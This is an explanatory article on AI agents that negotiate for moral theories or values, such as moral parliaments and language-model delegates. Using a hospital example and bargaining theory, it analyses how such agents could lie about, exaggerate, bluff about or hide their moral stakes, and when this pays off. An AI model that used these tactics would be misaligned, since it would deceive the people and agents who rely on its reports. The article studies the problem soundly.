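# Strategic misrepresentation of moral stakes by AI negotiators

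## Negotiators that speak for ethical positions

An AI agent can negotiate on behalf of an ethical position, much as a lawyer negotiates for a client. The position may be a whole moral theory, such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by the welfare they produce, or a single value, such as a rule against using animals. The idea comes in two main forms. One is the moral parliament, a thought experiment in which imaginary delegates bargain on behalf of the moral theories that a person finds plausible. In the other, researchers assign opposing values to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and the models negotiate for them.

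A moral stake is how much the outcome of an issue matters according to an ethical position. Each negotiator knows its own side's stakes better than the other negotiators do. A negotiator misrepresents its stakes strategically when it gives a false account of them to get a better deal.

### The moral parliament

The reason to let moral theories bargain is that people often have to act while unsure which theory is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The pie would please her most and the curry least. Kira gives 40% credence (degree of belief) to a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare. She gives 30% to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a flat prohibition on eating pork.

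Kira could follow the theory she believes most and order the pork pie, which she is 60% sure is wrong. She could instead order the linguine, which is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. But then she ignores how much is at stake according to each theory. The three dinners differ by only a little pleasure if only humans count, but some of them involve slaughtering creatures that matter morally if animals count too. Another method multiplies the worth of each dish according to each theory by Kira's credence in that theory, and adds up the results. This accounts for the stakes, but it requires a common scale for prohibitions and pleasures. A worse problem is that a theory Kira barely believes can determine her decisions if it assigns large enough numbers to them. Newberry and Ord, for example, imagine a theory on which killing an insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person.

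The moral parliament is meant to stay sensitive to stakes without allowing that takeover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested it in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) sketched a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates bargain for one another's support, then vote, and one does what the parliament decides. They bargain as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, so even a majority has reason to make deals. Bostrom's example is a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates give up their small influence on most issues, where the egoist delegates get their way, in return for concessions on the issues that matter most to utilitarianism. The person might end up living selfishly while donating part of their income to research on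 threats to humanity's survival.

Newberry and Ord expect a parliament of 100 delegates to settle on the lentil curry in Kira's case. Few delegates like it best, but none strongly objects to it.

Declaring every issue momentous does not increase a delegation's overall influence, because its size depends only on credence. But delegates choose where to use their influence, and what they get in return for a concession depends on what the others believe about their priorities, so they can still gain by lying about those priorities. Newberry and Ord note that most voting systems give voters an incentive to misrepresent their preferences, and suggest in a footnote that one could avoid the problem by stipulation, since the parliament is imaginary. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion on LessWrong, Bostrom likewise wanted to stipulate that delegates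 do not engage in blackmail, but admitted to having no full specification of the rule. Another participant wanted to restrict the delegates' "use of dirty tricks or deceit".

Stipulations like these are fine in a thought experiment, where one person plays all the parts, but they don't restrain software that has been instructed to get good terms for the theory it represents.

### Language models with assigned values

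*Automated Parliaments* is an early design for a moral parliament made of AI models. Its delegates represent utilitarianism, deontology (which judges actions by duties and prohibitions) and virtue ethics (which looks to good character). Each delegate drafts an answer to a moral question, the others rewrite the draft to suit their own theories, and all of them score the results. The experiment tested only the scoring. Three chatbots of the time, Claude, Bard and ChatGPT, saw 40 scored examples and then rated 20 new answers from the standpoint of each theory. Their error was 57.3% lower than with a plain request for a single score. This is some evidence that a model can judge what a theory would approve of, but it provides no evidence about how delegates would bargain, because the experiment did not include bargaining.

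In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one language model negotiate with each other, using opposing personas from a library of 25 pairs. One copy might favour strict protocol and the other improvisation, or one might reason from data and the other from emotion. These are values or temperaments more than moral theories, but the dilemmas are moral. In one, a hospital has a single ventilator left and two critical patients, a young parent and an elderly scientist whose research could save thousands. The copies have seven turns to agree on a concrete plan, and in training they receive zero reward if they fail to agree.

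Some agents also speak for recognisable ethical theories, though they mostly discuss rather than bargain. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes three that join students' discussions to represent care ethics, deontology and pragmatic ethics. In pilot sessions, simply telling an agent to adopt a deontological perspective often produced vague answers, so the researchers wrote a character for each agent. The deontologist's character is a philosophy student who stresses duties and worst cases. Training can also help, as in *MoralReason* (2025), where reinforcement learning made a model reason like a utilitarian or a deontologist.

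*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) summarizes earlier studies which found that language models can keep to an assigned role through many rounds of talks on several issues, and can infer the other side's undisclosed priorities from the conversation. Models are weaker at finding deals that leave both sides better off, but the study the paper cites for this dates from 2024, and they may well have improved since. The ability to infer priorities matters more here, because it gives the other side a reason to mislead the model about what it cares about.

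### What bargaining theory adds

Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with buyers and sellers. They use the term "private information" for what one party knows and the others do not. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) uses the sale of a piano to explain the trouble it causes. Erika owns the piano and Peter might buy it, but neither knows what it is worth to the other. Both name a price at the same moment, and if Peter's is higher than Erika's, they trade at the midpoint. If both named their true values, every sale that benefits both would go through.

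But Erika does better by naming slightly more than her true value. She loses only the sales where Peter's bid barely exceeds what the piano is worth to her, from which she would have gained almost nothing, and she gets a higher price in all the others. Peter has the same kind of reason to name less than his true value. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each party's bid is a linear function of the true value, then at best they trade only when the piano is worth at least 0.25 more to Peter than to Erika. As a result, 7 in every 16 sales that would have benefited both never happen. These are the least valuable sales, but Erika and Peter still lose about 16% of the total possible gain, even though neither has acted foolishly.

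A rule is incentive-compatible when honest reporting is each participant's best choice, given stated assumptions about what the others do. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Mechanism design theory* describes such a rule as one under which it is best for people "to put their cards on the table". Trading at the midpoint of two bids is not incentive-compatible. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that the 2007 prize honoured, is the study of which rules are incentive-compatible.

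The piano sale leaves out two things that are important in moral negotiation. One is what happens when talks fail. An agent's no-deal value is what it gets if there is no agreement, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School advises negotiators to reject any deal worse than the best they could get by walking away.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, replace the moral parliament with a marketplace. Each theory's representative owns a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory, and makes a contract only if it gains from it. In one of their cases, Jane wants to give away her savings and splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism, on which it is good to create happy people, and anti-natalism, on which it is wrong to create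 anyone. Without a contract, one representative spends half the money on a fertility programme and the other spends half on contraception. The effects cancel out, so the no-deal value is 0 for both. Putting all the money into malaria nets is worth 3 to each. Putting it all into a representative's own cause would be worth 10 to that representative, but neither has that option, so they agree on the nets.

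When the parties are theories, what should happen if they reach no deal is not always obvious. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant thought the natural choice was a lottery over the theories' top-ranked options, weighted by credence, and another suggested defaulting to the way a typical person lives. When the parties are software agents, whoever sets up the negotiation chooses the default.

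The piano sale also has only one issue. When there are several, each party can give way on what matters less to it in return for what matters more, which negotiators call logrolling. The Program on Negotiation's *What is Logrolling?* gives the example of a community group trying to stop a business from clearing two parcels of land. If one parcel has a greater diversity of species, the group should protect more of that parcel by conceding more on the other.

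Representatives of moral theories can also trade concessions across choices. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt in which Jenny faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between two theories. According to utilitarianism, killing the one is slightly better and funding the work on extinction is much better. According to common-sense morality, killing the one is much worse and helping the homeless is slightly better. If the theories' representatives bargain over each choice separately, they have nothing to exchange and can only toss a coin for each. If they bargain over both together, Jenny kills nobody and funds the work on extinction, so each theory gets its preferred outcome on the choice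 where it has more at stake.

But trading across issues requires knowing the other side's priorities as well as your own, as the Program on Negotiation notes. Jenny's representatives can find their deal because they both know what is at stake for each of them. Two agents with private information have to tell each other their stakes, and what an agent says affects what it gets.

### The hospital example

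Suppose a hospital leaves the negotiation of its research policy to two AI agents, Welfare and Rights. Welfare speaks for total welfare, and Rights speaks for a theory of individual rights that extends to animals. They must settle three issues: whether to allow animal trials (A), how strict the rules on patients' consent should be (B), and how much the hospital should report to the public (C). The agents want opposite outcomes on every issue. An agent gets its full stake in an issue if the decision goes its way, and nothing otherwise.

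| Issue | Welfare's stake | Rights' stake | Honest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: animal trials | 60 | 30 | Welfare's way |
| B: consent rules | 30 | 60 | Rights' way |
| C: public reporting | 10 | 10 | coin toss |

If the agents reach no agreement, the result is worth 20 to each. Each agent knows only its own column of stakes. Researchers already test language models on negotiations of this form. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), a hiring manager and a job candidate bargain over a contract, each with a private table of values that add up across issues.

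If both agents are honest, the trade is easy to find. Welfare gets its way on animal trials, Rights gets its way on consent, and they toss a coin for public reporting. Each can expect 60 plus half of 10, or 65. Tossing a coin for every issue would give each only 50.

Giving C to Welfare outright would be worth 70 to Welfare and 60 to Rights, both far above their no-deal value of 20. One reason to toss a coin for C instead is a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which Kaczmarek and colleagues also use. The rule selects the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their no-deal values. Giving C to Welfare produces gains of 50 and 40, whose product is 2,000, while the coin toss produces gains of 45 and 45, whose product is 2,025.

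The honest deal leaves each agent 45 points above its no-deal value, so either could accept a much worse deal and still gain. Suppose Welfare got its way on A and C, and a coin toss decided B. Welfare could then expect 85 points and Rights 30, and Rights would still do better to sign than to walk away. Welfare would therefore gain a lot by persuading Rights that no better deal was available.

Three kinds of misstatement might help with that. Exaggeration is overstating the position's stake in an issue, as Welfare would by putting its stake in consent rules at 55. Feigned commitment is claiming that a demand is non-negotiable when the agent would trade it, as Rights would by calling animal trials a matter of absolute principle while privately valuing them at 30. Hiding a priority is concealing an issue's importance or misdirecting the other side about it, as Welfare would by playing down animal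 trials and making a show of caring about public reporting.

Rights can do all of this too. When does an agent do better than 65 by misstating its stakes, and what happens if both agents try this?

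## What a moral stake is and what it means to misstate one

An agent can misstate its stakes only if there is some fact about what they are. In the hospital example, Welfare might say, "Animal trials matter twice as much to us as consent rules." This compares two stakes within one ethical position, and it is true because Welfare's stakes are 60 for animal trials and 30 for consent rules. Welfare might also say, "Animal trials matter more to us than they do to you." This compares stakes across two positions, so it is true or false only if the 60 in Welfare's column of the table and the 30 in Rights' column are in the same unit.

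### Comparing stakes within and between positions

Anyone can test whether an agent cares "twice as much" about one issue as another by offering it gambles. Welfare puts 60 on animal trials and 30 on consent, so it would be indifferent between getting its way on consent for certain and having a 50% chance of getting its way on animal trials. Economists use choices like this to assign numbers, called utilities, to an agent's preferences.

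If we multiply all of Welfare's utilities by 1,000, including its no-deal value, its stakes become 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000, but it is still indifferent between the same gambles and would still walk away from the same offers. The unit is arbitrary, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, and each column of the hospital table adds up to 100 only by convention. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) make the same point about people in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Alice's and Bob's preferences alone give no meaning to the claim that the gap between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the gap between beer and vodka for Bob.

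Even without a common unit, an issue can in one sense matter more to one position than to another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) note in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that a choice can be unusually important by one theory's own standards and fairly ordinary by another's. In the hospital, animal trials make up 60% of Welfare's total stake and 30% of Rights'. But these shares depend on which issues the agents are negotiating. If they also had to settle an issue worth 900 to Welfare, animal trials would fall to 6% of Welfare's total.

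Even comparisons within a position can be neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that Kantian ethics does not hold that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. If Rights represents such a theory, its 60 and 30 are somebody's interpretation. An interpreter has more evidence when a theory permits some trade-offs. For example, if a theory permits killing an innocent person only to save at least 1,000 others, it is natural to treat killing as 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die.

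### The dispute over a common scale

Whether theories share a scale matters most for the credence-weighted sum that Kira could have used to choose her dinner. Philosophers call choosing the option with the highest sum "maximising expected choiceworthiness". An option's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons to choose it.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives the example of someone who could lie to avoid a slight social awkwardness. This person has one-third credence in Kantian ethics and two-thirds in utilitarianism. Telling the truth is worth 10 according to Kantian ethics and 1 according to utilitarianism, while lying is worth −100 and 2. If each value is weighted by credence, the totals are 4 for the truth and −32 for the lie, so under this rule the person should tell the truth despite thinking that lying is probably right. But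 multiplying the utilitarian figures by anything over 55 gives lying the higher total, even though utilitarianism itself still recommends lying, as it did before. Anyone who uses the rule therefore needs a reason to choose one set of units over another.

In Newberry and Ord's case Kira's Dinner, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Part of the comparison is easy because three of her four moral theories are forms of utilitarianism that count her own pleasure, so it can serve as a common unit. Suppose linguine would give her 1 unit more pleasure than curry. All three forms count that pleasure, and her credence in them totals 80%. Only one of them, in which she has 10% credence, counts the harm to the clams. The remaining theory prohibits pork and is neutral between these two dishes. Curry therefore beats linguine if the harm to the clams is more than 8 units.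 A delegate that reported a harm of 10 when its theory implied 5 would be making a false statement that could change what Kira eats.

The pork pie is harder to assess, because the case gives no way to weigh pleasure against a flat prohibition. Some philosophers reply that all moral theories measure choiceworthiness on one universal scale. If so, there is always a fact about which position has more at stake, but it is hard to see how anyone would discover it. On this view, a theory with all its stakes multiplied by 1,000 is a different theory, an "amplification" of the original. Both theories give the same verdict on every choice and the same explanations, so Baker argues that raw intuition is the main way to decide between them.

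A shared scale also allows improbable theories to dominate decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient but knows that about 10 billion billion of them are alive at any time. That is over a billion for every human, so even a tiny credence in insect suffering can direct nearly all of Heiyau's time and money towards relieving it. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, complains that it lets one small part of a person "bully" the rest.

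Not everyone thinks fanaticism is a mistake. Many people would take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives over saving one life for certain. Why should they choose differently if one in a million is instead their credence in a religion that says converting somebody is as good as saving a billion lives? Plant answers that saving lives certainly has value, whereas the conversion very probably has none. The difference is real, but it isn't obvious why it should matter, since in both cases the person will almost certainly achieve nothing.

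Normalisation is one way to prevent one position from taking over a decision. It rescales each position's stakes so that none gains weight merely because its numbers are larger. The simplest version scores each position's best available option 1 and its worst 0. Other versions equalise a measure of spread, such as the variance, across positions.

The simple version has an odd result for Kira. Suppose the pleasure she gets from linguine is exactly halfway between what she gets from pie and from curry. Linguine scores 0.5 on the theory that counts only humans, and 1 on both the theory that counts pigs but not clams and the pork prohibition. Weighted by her credences, its total is at least 0.7. Curry scores 0 on the humans-only theory, in which she has 40% credence, so its total cannot exceed 0.6. Kira orders the linguine however much the clams suffer, because the rescaling makes a small difference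 in her own pleasure count as much as the slaughter of an animal.

Baker objects to normalisation on these grounds. A person might split their credence equally between Peter Singer's demanding view of charity and Dudeism, a self-styled religion that advises people to take it easy. Normalisation gives the two views equal influence, although giving to charity is extremely important according to Singer and very little is at stake according to Dudeism. Normalisation also does not remove the incentive to lie. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a LessWrong post, reports that every method it considers can leave a theory with an incentive to misreport.

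Bargaining between moral theories avoids the need to compare their stakes. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that two agents can make a deal without an exchange rate between their utilities, and show that multiplying one theory's utilities by ten doesn't change the deal chosen by Nash's rule. Bargaining usually prevents fanaticism too, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found exceptions when a failure to agree would be disastrous for the more credible theory. For example, a theory with 1% credence might do about as well with no deal as with its opponent's favourite option. It then gets its own favourite outright if the opponent would lose over 100 times as much from having no deal as from giving in.

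Methods that avoid comparisons may have a drawback. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that several of them, including variance normalisation, can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite choices according to every theory the person finds plausible. Bargaining has the same weakness when it is done separately for each decision, as in the example of Jenny's two coin tosses.

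### Does treating more decisions as important bring more influence?

Newberry and Ord claim that a theory in the moral parliament gains no overall influence by treating more situations as high-stakes. The hospital example is a rough test of this claim, since its agents bargain under Nash's rule instead of voting.

First, suppose that Welfare really cares equally about all three issues, with a stake of 33⅓ in each. Rights' stakes are still 30, 60 and 10, and both no-deal values are still 20. Nash's rule gives Rights its way on consent and Welfare its way on public reporting, with a 29-in-30 chance that Welfare also gets its way on animal trials. This deal is worth about 65.6 to Welfare, almost the same as the 65 it got with its original stakes. Caring about more issues has brought it hardly any extra influence, much as Newberry and Ord would expect.

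If Welfare has its original stakes of 60, 30 and 10 but claims to care equally about all three issues, the agents reach the same deal, which is now worth 58 plus 10, or 68, to Welfare. Welfare gains 3 by lying, while Rights gets 61 instead of 65. Newberry and Ord's claim is plausible for delegates that report their stakes truthfully, but it does not carry over to delegates that lie about them.

### Lies, bluffs and honest mistakes

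Whether an exaggeration is a lie depends on what the agent believes. A reasonable test of what a software agent believes is which figure it uses to make its own choices. The table shows five things Welfare might do about consent rules, where its true stake is 30.

| Kind of conduct | What Welfare does | Why it could mislead Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Reports a stake of 55 but uses 30 in its own choices | The figure is false, and Welfare knows it |
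| Bluff | Threatens to walk away unless it wins on consent, though it would sign anyway | Welfare would not carry out the threat |
| Silence | Never mentions that it would give way on consent | Rights may assume that Welfare would hold firm |
| Misleading truth | Points out, correctly, that it raised consent first | Rights may infer that consent is Welfare's top priority |
| Sincere overstatement | Reports 55 and uses 55 in its own choices | The figure is false, but Welfare believes it |

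A bluff may involve no false statement about stakes. Welfare could report 60, 30 and 10 accurately and still threaten to leave over consent. If it says outright that it will leave, knowing that it won't, it is lying about its intentions. Silence is harder to classify, because negotiators don't normally have to disclose everything. It looks much more like deception if both agents have promised to list their priorities. These differences affect what a rule can achieve. A ban on false statements does nothing about silence or statements that are true but misleading, and a penalty for lying does not deter an agent that believes what it says.

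A delegate whose theory gives moral weight to insects might report that a pesticide ban matters a billion times more than the loss of human welfare it would cause. If welfare is the common unit and the theory does imply that figure, the report is true. Other delegates may find the result fanatical, but a perfect lie detector would not help them. They would need another way to settle disputes, such as the marketplace of Kaczmarek and colleagues, where reporting larger stakes does not increase a theory's share of the resources. If the theories have no common unit, "a billion times" is neither true nor false as a comparison between them.

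A delegate can also come to believe its own inflated claim. Suppose Welfare lies that its stake in consent is 55, then later reads the figure in the transcript and adopts it. Its reports are now sincere but still exaggerated, because its position gives consent only 30. This can hurt its own side. Given a choice between winning on animal trials and winning on both consent and public reporting, Welfare should choose the trials, which are worth 60, over the other two issues, which are worth 40 together. But it now values those two at 65, so it chooses them. A liar that kept track of its real stakes would choose the trials, at least if it didn't need to act consistently with its lie. An agent's choices, when they affect its own side's outcome, can therefore distinguish a lie from a sincere overstatement made in the same words.

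When a language model plays a persona, the stakes it reports are the persona's. The model may have preferences of its own, and the person who wrote its instructions may want something different from both. A model that speaks for total welfare can truthfully say "animal trials matter more to us than consent", whatever the model itself prefers, just as an actor who plays a miser isn't lying about money. If its instructions put the stake in consent at 30 and it reports 55, it has misstated that stake. If the instructions also tell it to report 55, the report is just as false, but much of the responsibility lies with whoever wrote them.

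Many personas don't specify how much each issue matters. If a model is told only to be a passionate defender of animals, animal trials could matter to its persona twice as much as consent or ten times as much. A model that says "ten times" may be inventing the persona's stakes rather than misreporting them. Researchers who want to measure misrepresentation therefore need to set the stakes before the talks begin, as the private tables of values do in the contract negotiation between a hiring manager and a job candidate.

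### Why moral stakes are harder to check than prices

Erika can exaggerate what her piano is worth to her, but Peter can look up the prices of similar pianos or ask to see her receipt. Her past purchases might also show how much she usually spends on music. This evidence won't tell him exactly how much she values the piano, but it limits what she can plausibly claim. If she instead exaggerates how much a theory of animal rights or a rule about consent matters to her, Peter has no market prices, receipts or past purchases to check.

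A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests using money as the common scale, treating $1 as equally valuable according to every theory, but concedes that this could give pathological answers for theories on which dollars don't matter. If a dollar is worth almost nothing according to a theory, all that theory's other stakes look enormous when measured in dollars.

Claims within a position are easier to test because they imply what the agent should choose. If Welfare says that its stakes in trials and consent are 60 and 55, it should prefer a certain win on consent to a 60% chance of winning on trials, worth only 36. With its true stake of 30 in consent, it would prefer the gamble. Rights could offer Welfare that choice, and staying consistent with the lie would lose Welfare 6 points, but only if the offer is real rather than hypothetical. No such offer can expose an agent that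 has multiplied all its stakes by 1,000, since that changes none of its choices.

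## Exaggerating how much an issue matters

The rule that turns reports into decisions determines whether an agent gains by multiplying all its reported stakes by 1,000. Suppose agents can report stakes of any size, and the hospital decides each issue in favor of the agent that reports the larger stake, tossing a coin if there is a tie.

If both agents are honest, they reach the usual deal, worth 65 to each. But if only Rights is honest, Welfare can report 1,000 for every issue and win all three, which gives Welfare 100 and Rights 0. If both exaggerate, the agent that reports the larger number wins, and either can always report a larger one. For simplicity, this example assumes that an exaggerating agent calls every issue infinitely important. Two exaggerators then tie on every issue, and the coin tosses give each an average of 50.

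| | Rights is honest | Rights exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Welfare is honest** | Welfare 65, Rights 65 | Welfare 0, Rights 100 |
| **Welfare exaggerates** | Welfare 100, Rights 0 | Welfare 50, Rights 50 |

Welfare does better by exaggerating, whether or not Rights does. It gets 100 instead of 65 if Rights is honest, and 50 instead of 0 if Rights exaggerates. The same is true for Rights, so both exaggerate and each gets 50, although each would have got 65 if both had been honest. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent loses 15 points because the coin tosses don't reflect that trials matter more to Welfare and consent matters more to Rights.

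Being able to walk away gives an agent some protection against exaggeration. Rights would choose its no-deal value of 20 over a deal worth 0, which would leave Welfare with only 20 too. But Welfare can still gain from a smaller lie. If it exaggerates only its stake in public reporting, it gets its way on trials and reporting, worth 70 to Welfare. Rights still gets its way on consent, worth 60 to Rights, so it has no reason to leave.

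### Distorting stakes under Nash's rule

Nash's rule is harder to exploit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply a version of it to moral theories that allows for unequal credences, called the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution. For two theories, it selects the option *a* that maximizes

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁(a) is the value of option a under the first theory, d₁ is the value of no deal under that theory, and p₁ is the person's credence in the theory. The options include lotteries. Each further theory adds another factor to the formula. With equal credences, the formula selects the same deal as the simple product of gains used earlier for the hospital.

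Welfare still gains nothing by multiplying all its figures, including its no-deal value, by 1,000, because the product grows by the same factor for every option. Splitting a theory into two identical copies that share its credence doesn't help either, because the copies' factors multiply to give the original factor.

Careless exaggeration can even leave a party worse off. Suppose Welfare reports stakes of 600, 300 and 100 but leaves its no-deal value at 20. It has then claimed that a breakdown in talks would be almost as bad as losing every issue, which makes it look as if it has much to gain from agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that a party with little to gain is in a stronger position. The rule gives public reporting to Rights, and Welfare's result falls from 65 to 60.

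Exaggeration can also be useless when there is only one yes-or-no issue. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves describes someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than abstaining, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. If the default is a lottery weighted by credence, Nash's rule recommends eating meat with 90% probability, however serious the wrong would be. Stakes affect the rule's recommendation only when there are more options, because the rule can then consider how much each issue matters to a theory compared with the others.

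An agent can gain by misreporting those relative stakes. The next table shows the outcome of four different reports by Rights when Welfare reports honestly. The agents have equal weight, lotteries are allowed, and each agent's no-deal value is fixed at 20.

| Rights' report (A, B, C) | What Rights wins | True value to Rights | True value to Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 60, 10 (honest) | B, and a 50% chance of C | 65 | 65 |
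| 44, 46, 10 | B and C | 70 | 60 |
| 55, 35, 10 | B and C, and an 11% chance of A | 73 | 54 |
| 65, 25, 10 | An 82% chance of A | 25 | 51 |

With the report of 55, 35 and 10, Rights seems to lose a lot by giving up animal trials and to gain only modestly by winning consent. The rule therefore also gives Rights public reporting and a small chance of stopping the trials. According to the report, the deal is worth about 51 to Rights, less than the 54 it is worth to Welfare, but its actual value to Rights is 73.

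In the last row, Rights tells the same lie but exaggerates too much. It now seems to care about trials even more than Welfare does, relative to the other issues, so the rule lets Rights have them most of the time. Rights has traded an issue worth 60 for a good chance at one worth 30. It would have done best, getting almost 75, by exaggerating until its report almost matched Welfare's 60, 30 and 10. But Welfare's stakes are private, so Rights has to guess how far it can exaggerate.

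Lying can also backfire when both agents do it. Suppose Rights reports 55 for trials, 35 for consent and 10 for public reporting, while Welfare reports 35, 55 and 10. Of trials and consent, each agent has ranked first the one it cares less about. The rule gives trials to Rights and consent to Welfare and tosses a coin for public reporting. Each agent gets 60 by its reported values but 35 by its true ones. The situation resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. It isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that expects the other to tell this lie does better by staying honest, which brings it 54.

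### Lies that neither side wants to change

Better-chosen lies can do much less damage. Economists look for Nash equilibria, pairs of reports in which each is the best reply to the other.

The simplest case is a single good, such as a research fund that two agents must divide. Each wants as much money as possible, so it can lie only about how quickly extra money loses its value. Nash's rule gives less to an agent that gets most of its benefit from the first part of the fund. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that an agent should therefore claim that the last pound is worth as much to it as the first, whatever the other agent reports. If both do so, they split the fund equally. In an example from Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, honest reports would give one-third to an agent with diminishing gains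 and two-thirds to an agent without them. The first agent can get half by exaggerating what the later money is worth, and the second cannot exaggerate in response because it already values every pound equally.

That result assumes that neither agent may claim that extra money becomes more valuable as its share grows. Without this restriction, Gómez found many equilibria. In the example, the first agent could get anywhere from a quarter to a half, and an agent that could commit to a report first could choose among these outcomes.

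With several goods, agents can also lie about which they prefer. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found that agents can settle on lies that neither wants to change and still reach a deal they could have reached by trading honestly from equal budgets. In the hospital example, suppose each agent has 50 units of play money to spend on chances of getting its way. Certainty costs 44 units for trials, 44 for consent and 12 for public reporting. Welfare buys trials and spends its last 6 units on a 50% chance of winning public reporting. Rights buys consent and the other 50% chance. This honest deal is worth 65 to each agent.

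Now suppose there is no play money and both agents falsely report stakes of 44, 44 and 12. Under these reports, many deals appear to be worth 50 to each agent, and Nash's rule ranks them equally. If the agents break the tie in favour of the honest deal, neither can gain by changing its report, so two lying agents can reach the same deal as two honest ones. Other matching reports support other deals, ranging from one worth 75 to Rights and 50 to Welfare to one worth 50 to Rights and 75 to Welfare.

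The theorem is encouraging, but it doesn't show how agents with private stakes would find matching lies or agree on how to break the tie. Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, obtained a similar result for a rule that normalises each agent's utilities and adds them up, so lies need not ruin the outcome under normalisation either.

### When the listener discounts the claim

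These rules all treat reports as true, but a negotiator can discount what it hears. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both.

Suppose the hospital's board wants to give consent rules the weight they deserve, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only Welfare knows the right weight, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and Welfare always wants the board to choose a weight 0.1 too high. If the board believed exact figures from Welfare, Welfare would add 0.1 to each. The board would learn to subtract 0.1, so Welfare would add 0.2, and so on until the figures were useless to the board.

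A vaguer claim can still be credible. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) calculate in *Comparative cheap talk* that with this bias, the sender can credibly say whether the figure is below or above 0.3. The board responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the true figure is 0.2, Welfare would like the board to choose 0.3. The response to "low" is 0.15 away from that and the response to "high" is 0.35 away, so Welfare admits that the figure is low. A smaller bias allows finer categories, but if the bias is above 0.25, the board learns nothing even from a claim of "low" or "high".

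Welfare and the board want nearly the same thing, but Welfare and Rights want opposite outcomes on every issue, so on any single issue Welfare would say "high" whatever the truth was. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, no message is informative if the parties' interests are completely opposed, or if the sender always wants the receiver to do the same thing. The listener then ignores honest claims as well as exaggerated ones, so exaggeration gains nothing. If Welfare and Rights ignore each other's claims and toss a coin for every issue, each gets 50, the same as in the prisoner's dilemma.

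### Why a ranking can be believable

A comparison can be credible even when the speaker has a strong incentive to exaggerate. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give the example of a professor who wants an employer to hire all the professor's students. If the professor calls every student excellent, the employer has no reason to believe it. But if the professor ranks one student above another, the praise for the first counts against the second.

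Suppose a professor ranks two students for an employer, who hires anyone with an expected quality of at least 0.6. Each student's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Without a ranking, the employer expects 0.5 from each and hires neither. After hearing the ranking, the employer expects about 0.67 from the better student and 0.33 from the other, and hires the better one. The professor would rather place the better student, so the ranking is honest. With many students, the employer can learn almost everything the professor knows from a full ranking.

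The argument works best when the two things compared are similar in other respects. If the professor has a known favourite, the employer should be suspicious when that student comes first. But a ranking can still be informative despite a fair amount of favouritism. In one version of the model, where the sender's bias is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, this holds if the sender gives one of two issues up to three times the weight of the other. With enough unrelated issues, some pair will usually be similar enough to compare. Chakraborty and Harbaugh suggest that even a liberal and a conservative who disagree about everything could communicate this way.

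Bargaining adds the further condition that the parties must settle the issues together. *Cheap talk comparisons in multi-issue bargaining* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2003) considers a country that makes its neighbour a final offer of land in two border regions. Only the neighbour knows how much it values land in each. If the neighbour can accept one offer and reject the other, it has reason to lie about which region it prefers, because the first country would offer less land there and expect it to accept anyway. If the neighbour must accept or reject both offers together, it gains by telling the truth, because the first country then concentrates its concessions in the region the neighbour values more.

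In their numerical example, the chance of agreement on both regions is 25% if the offers are separate, about 61% if they are a package, and just over 70% if the neighbour also says which region it prefers. In the last case, the first country gives up less land on average than in the other two, yet both countries do better.

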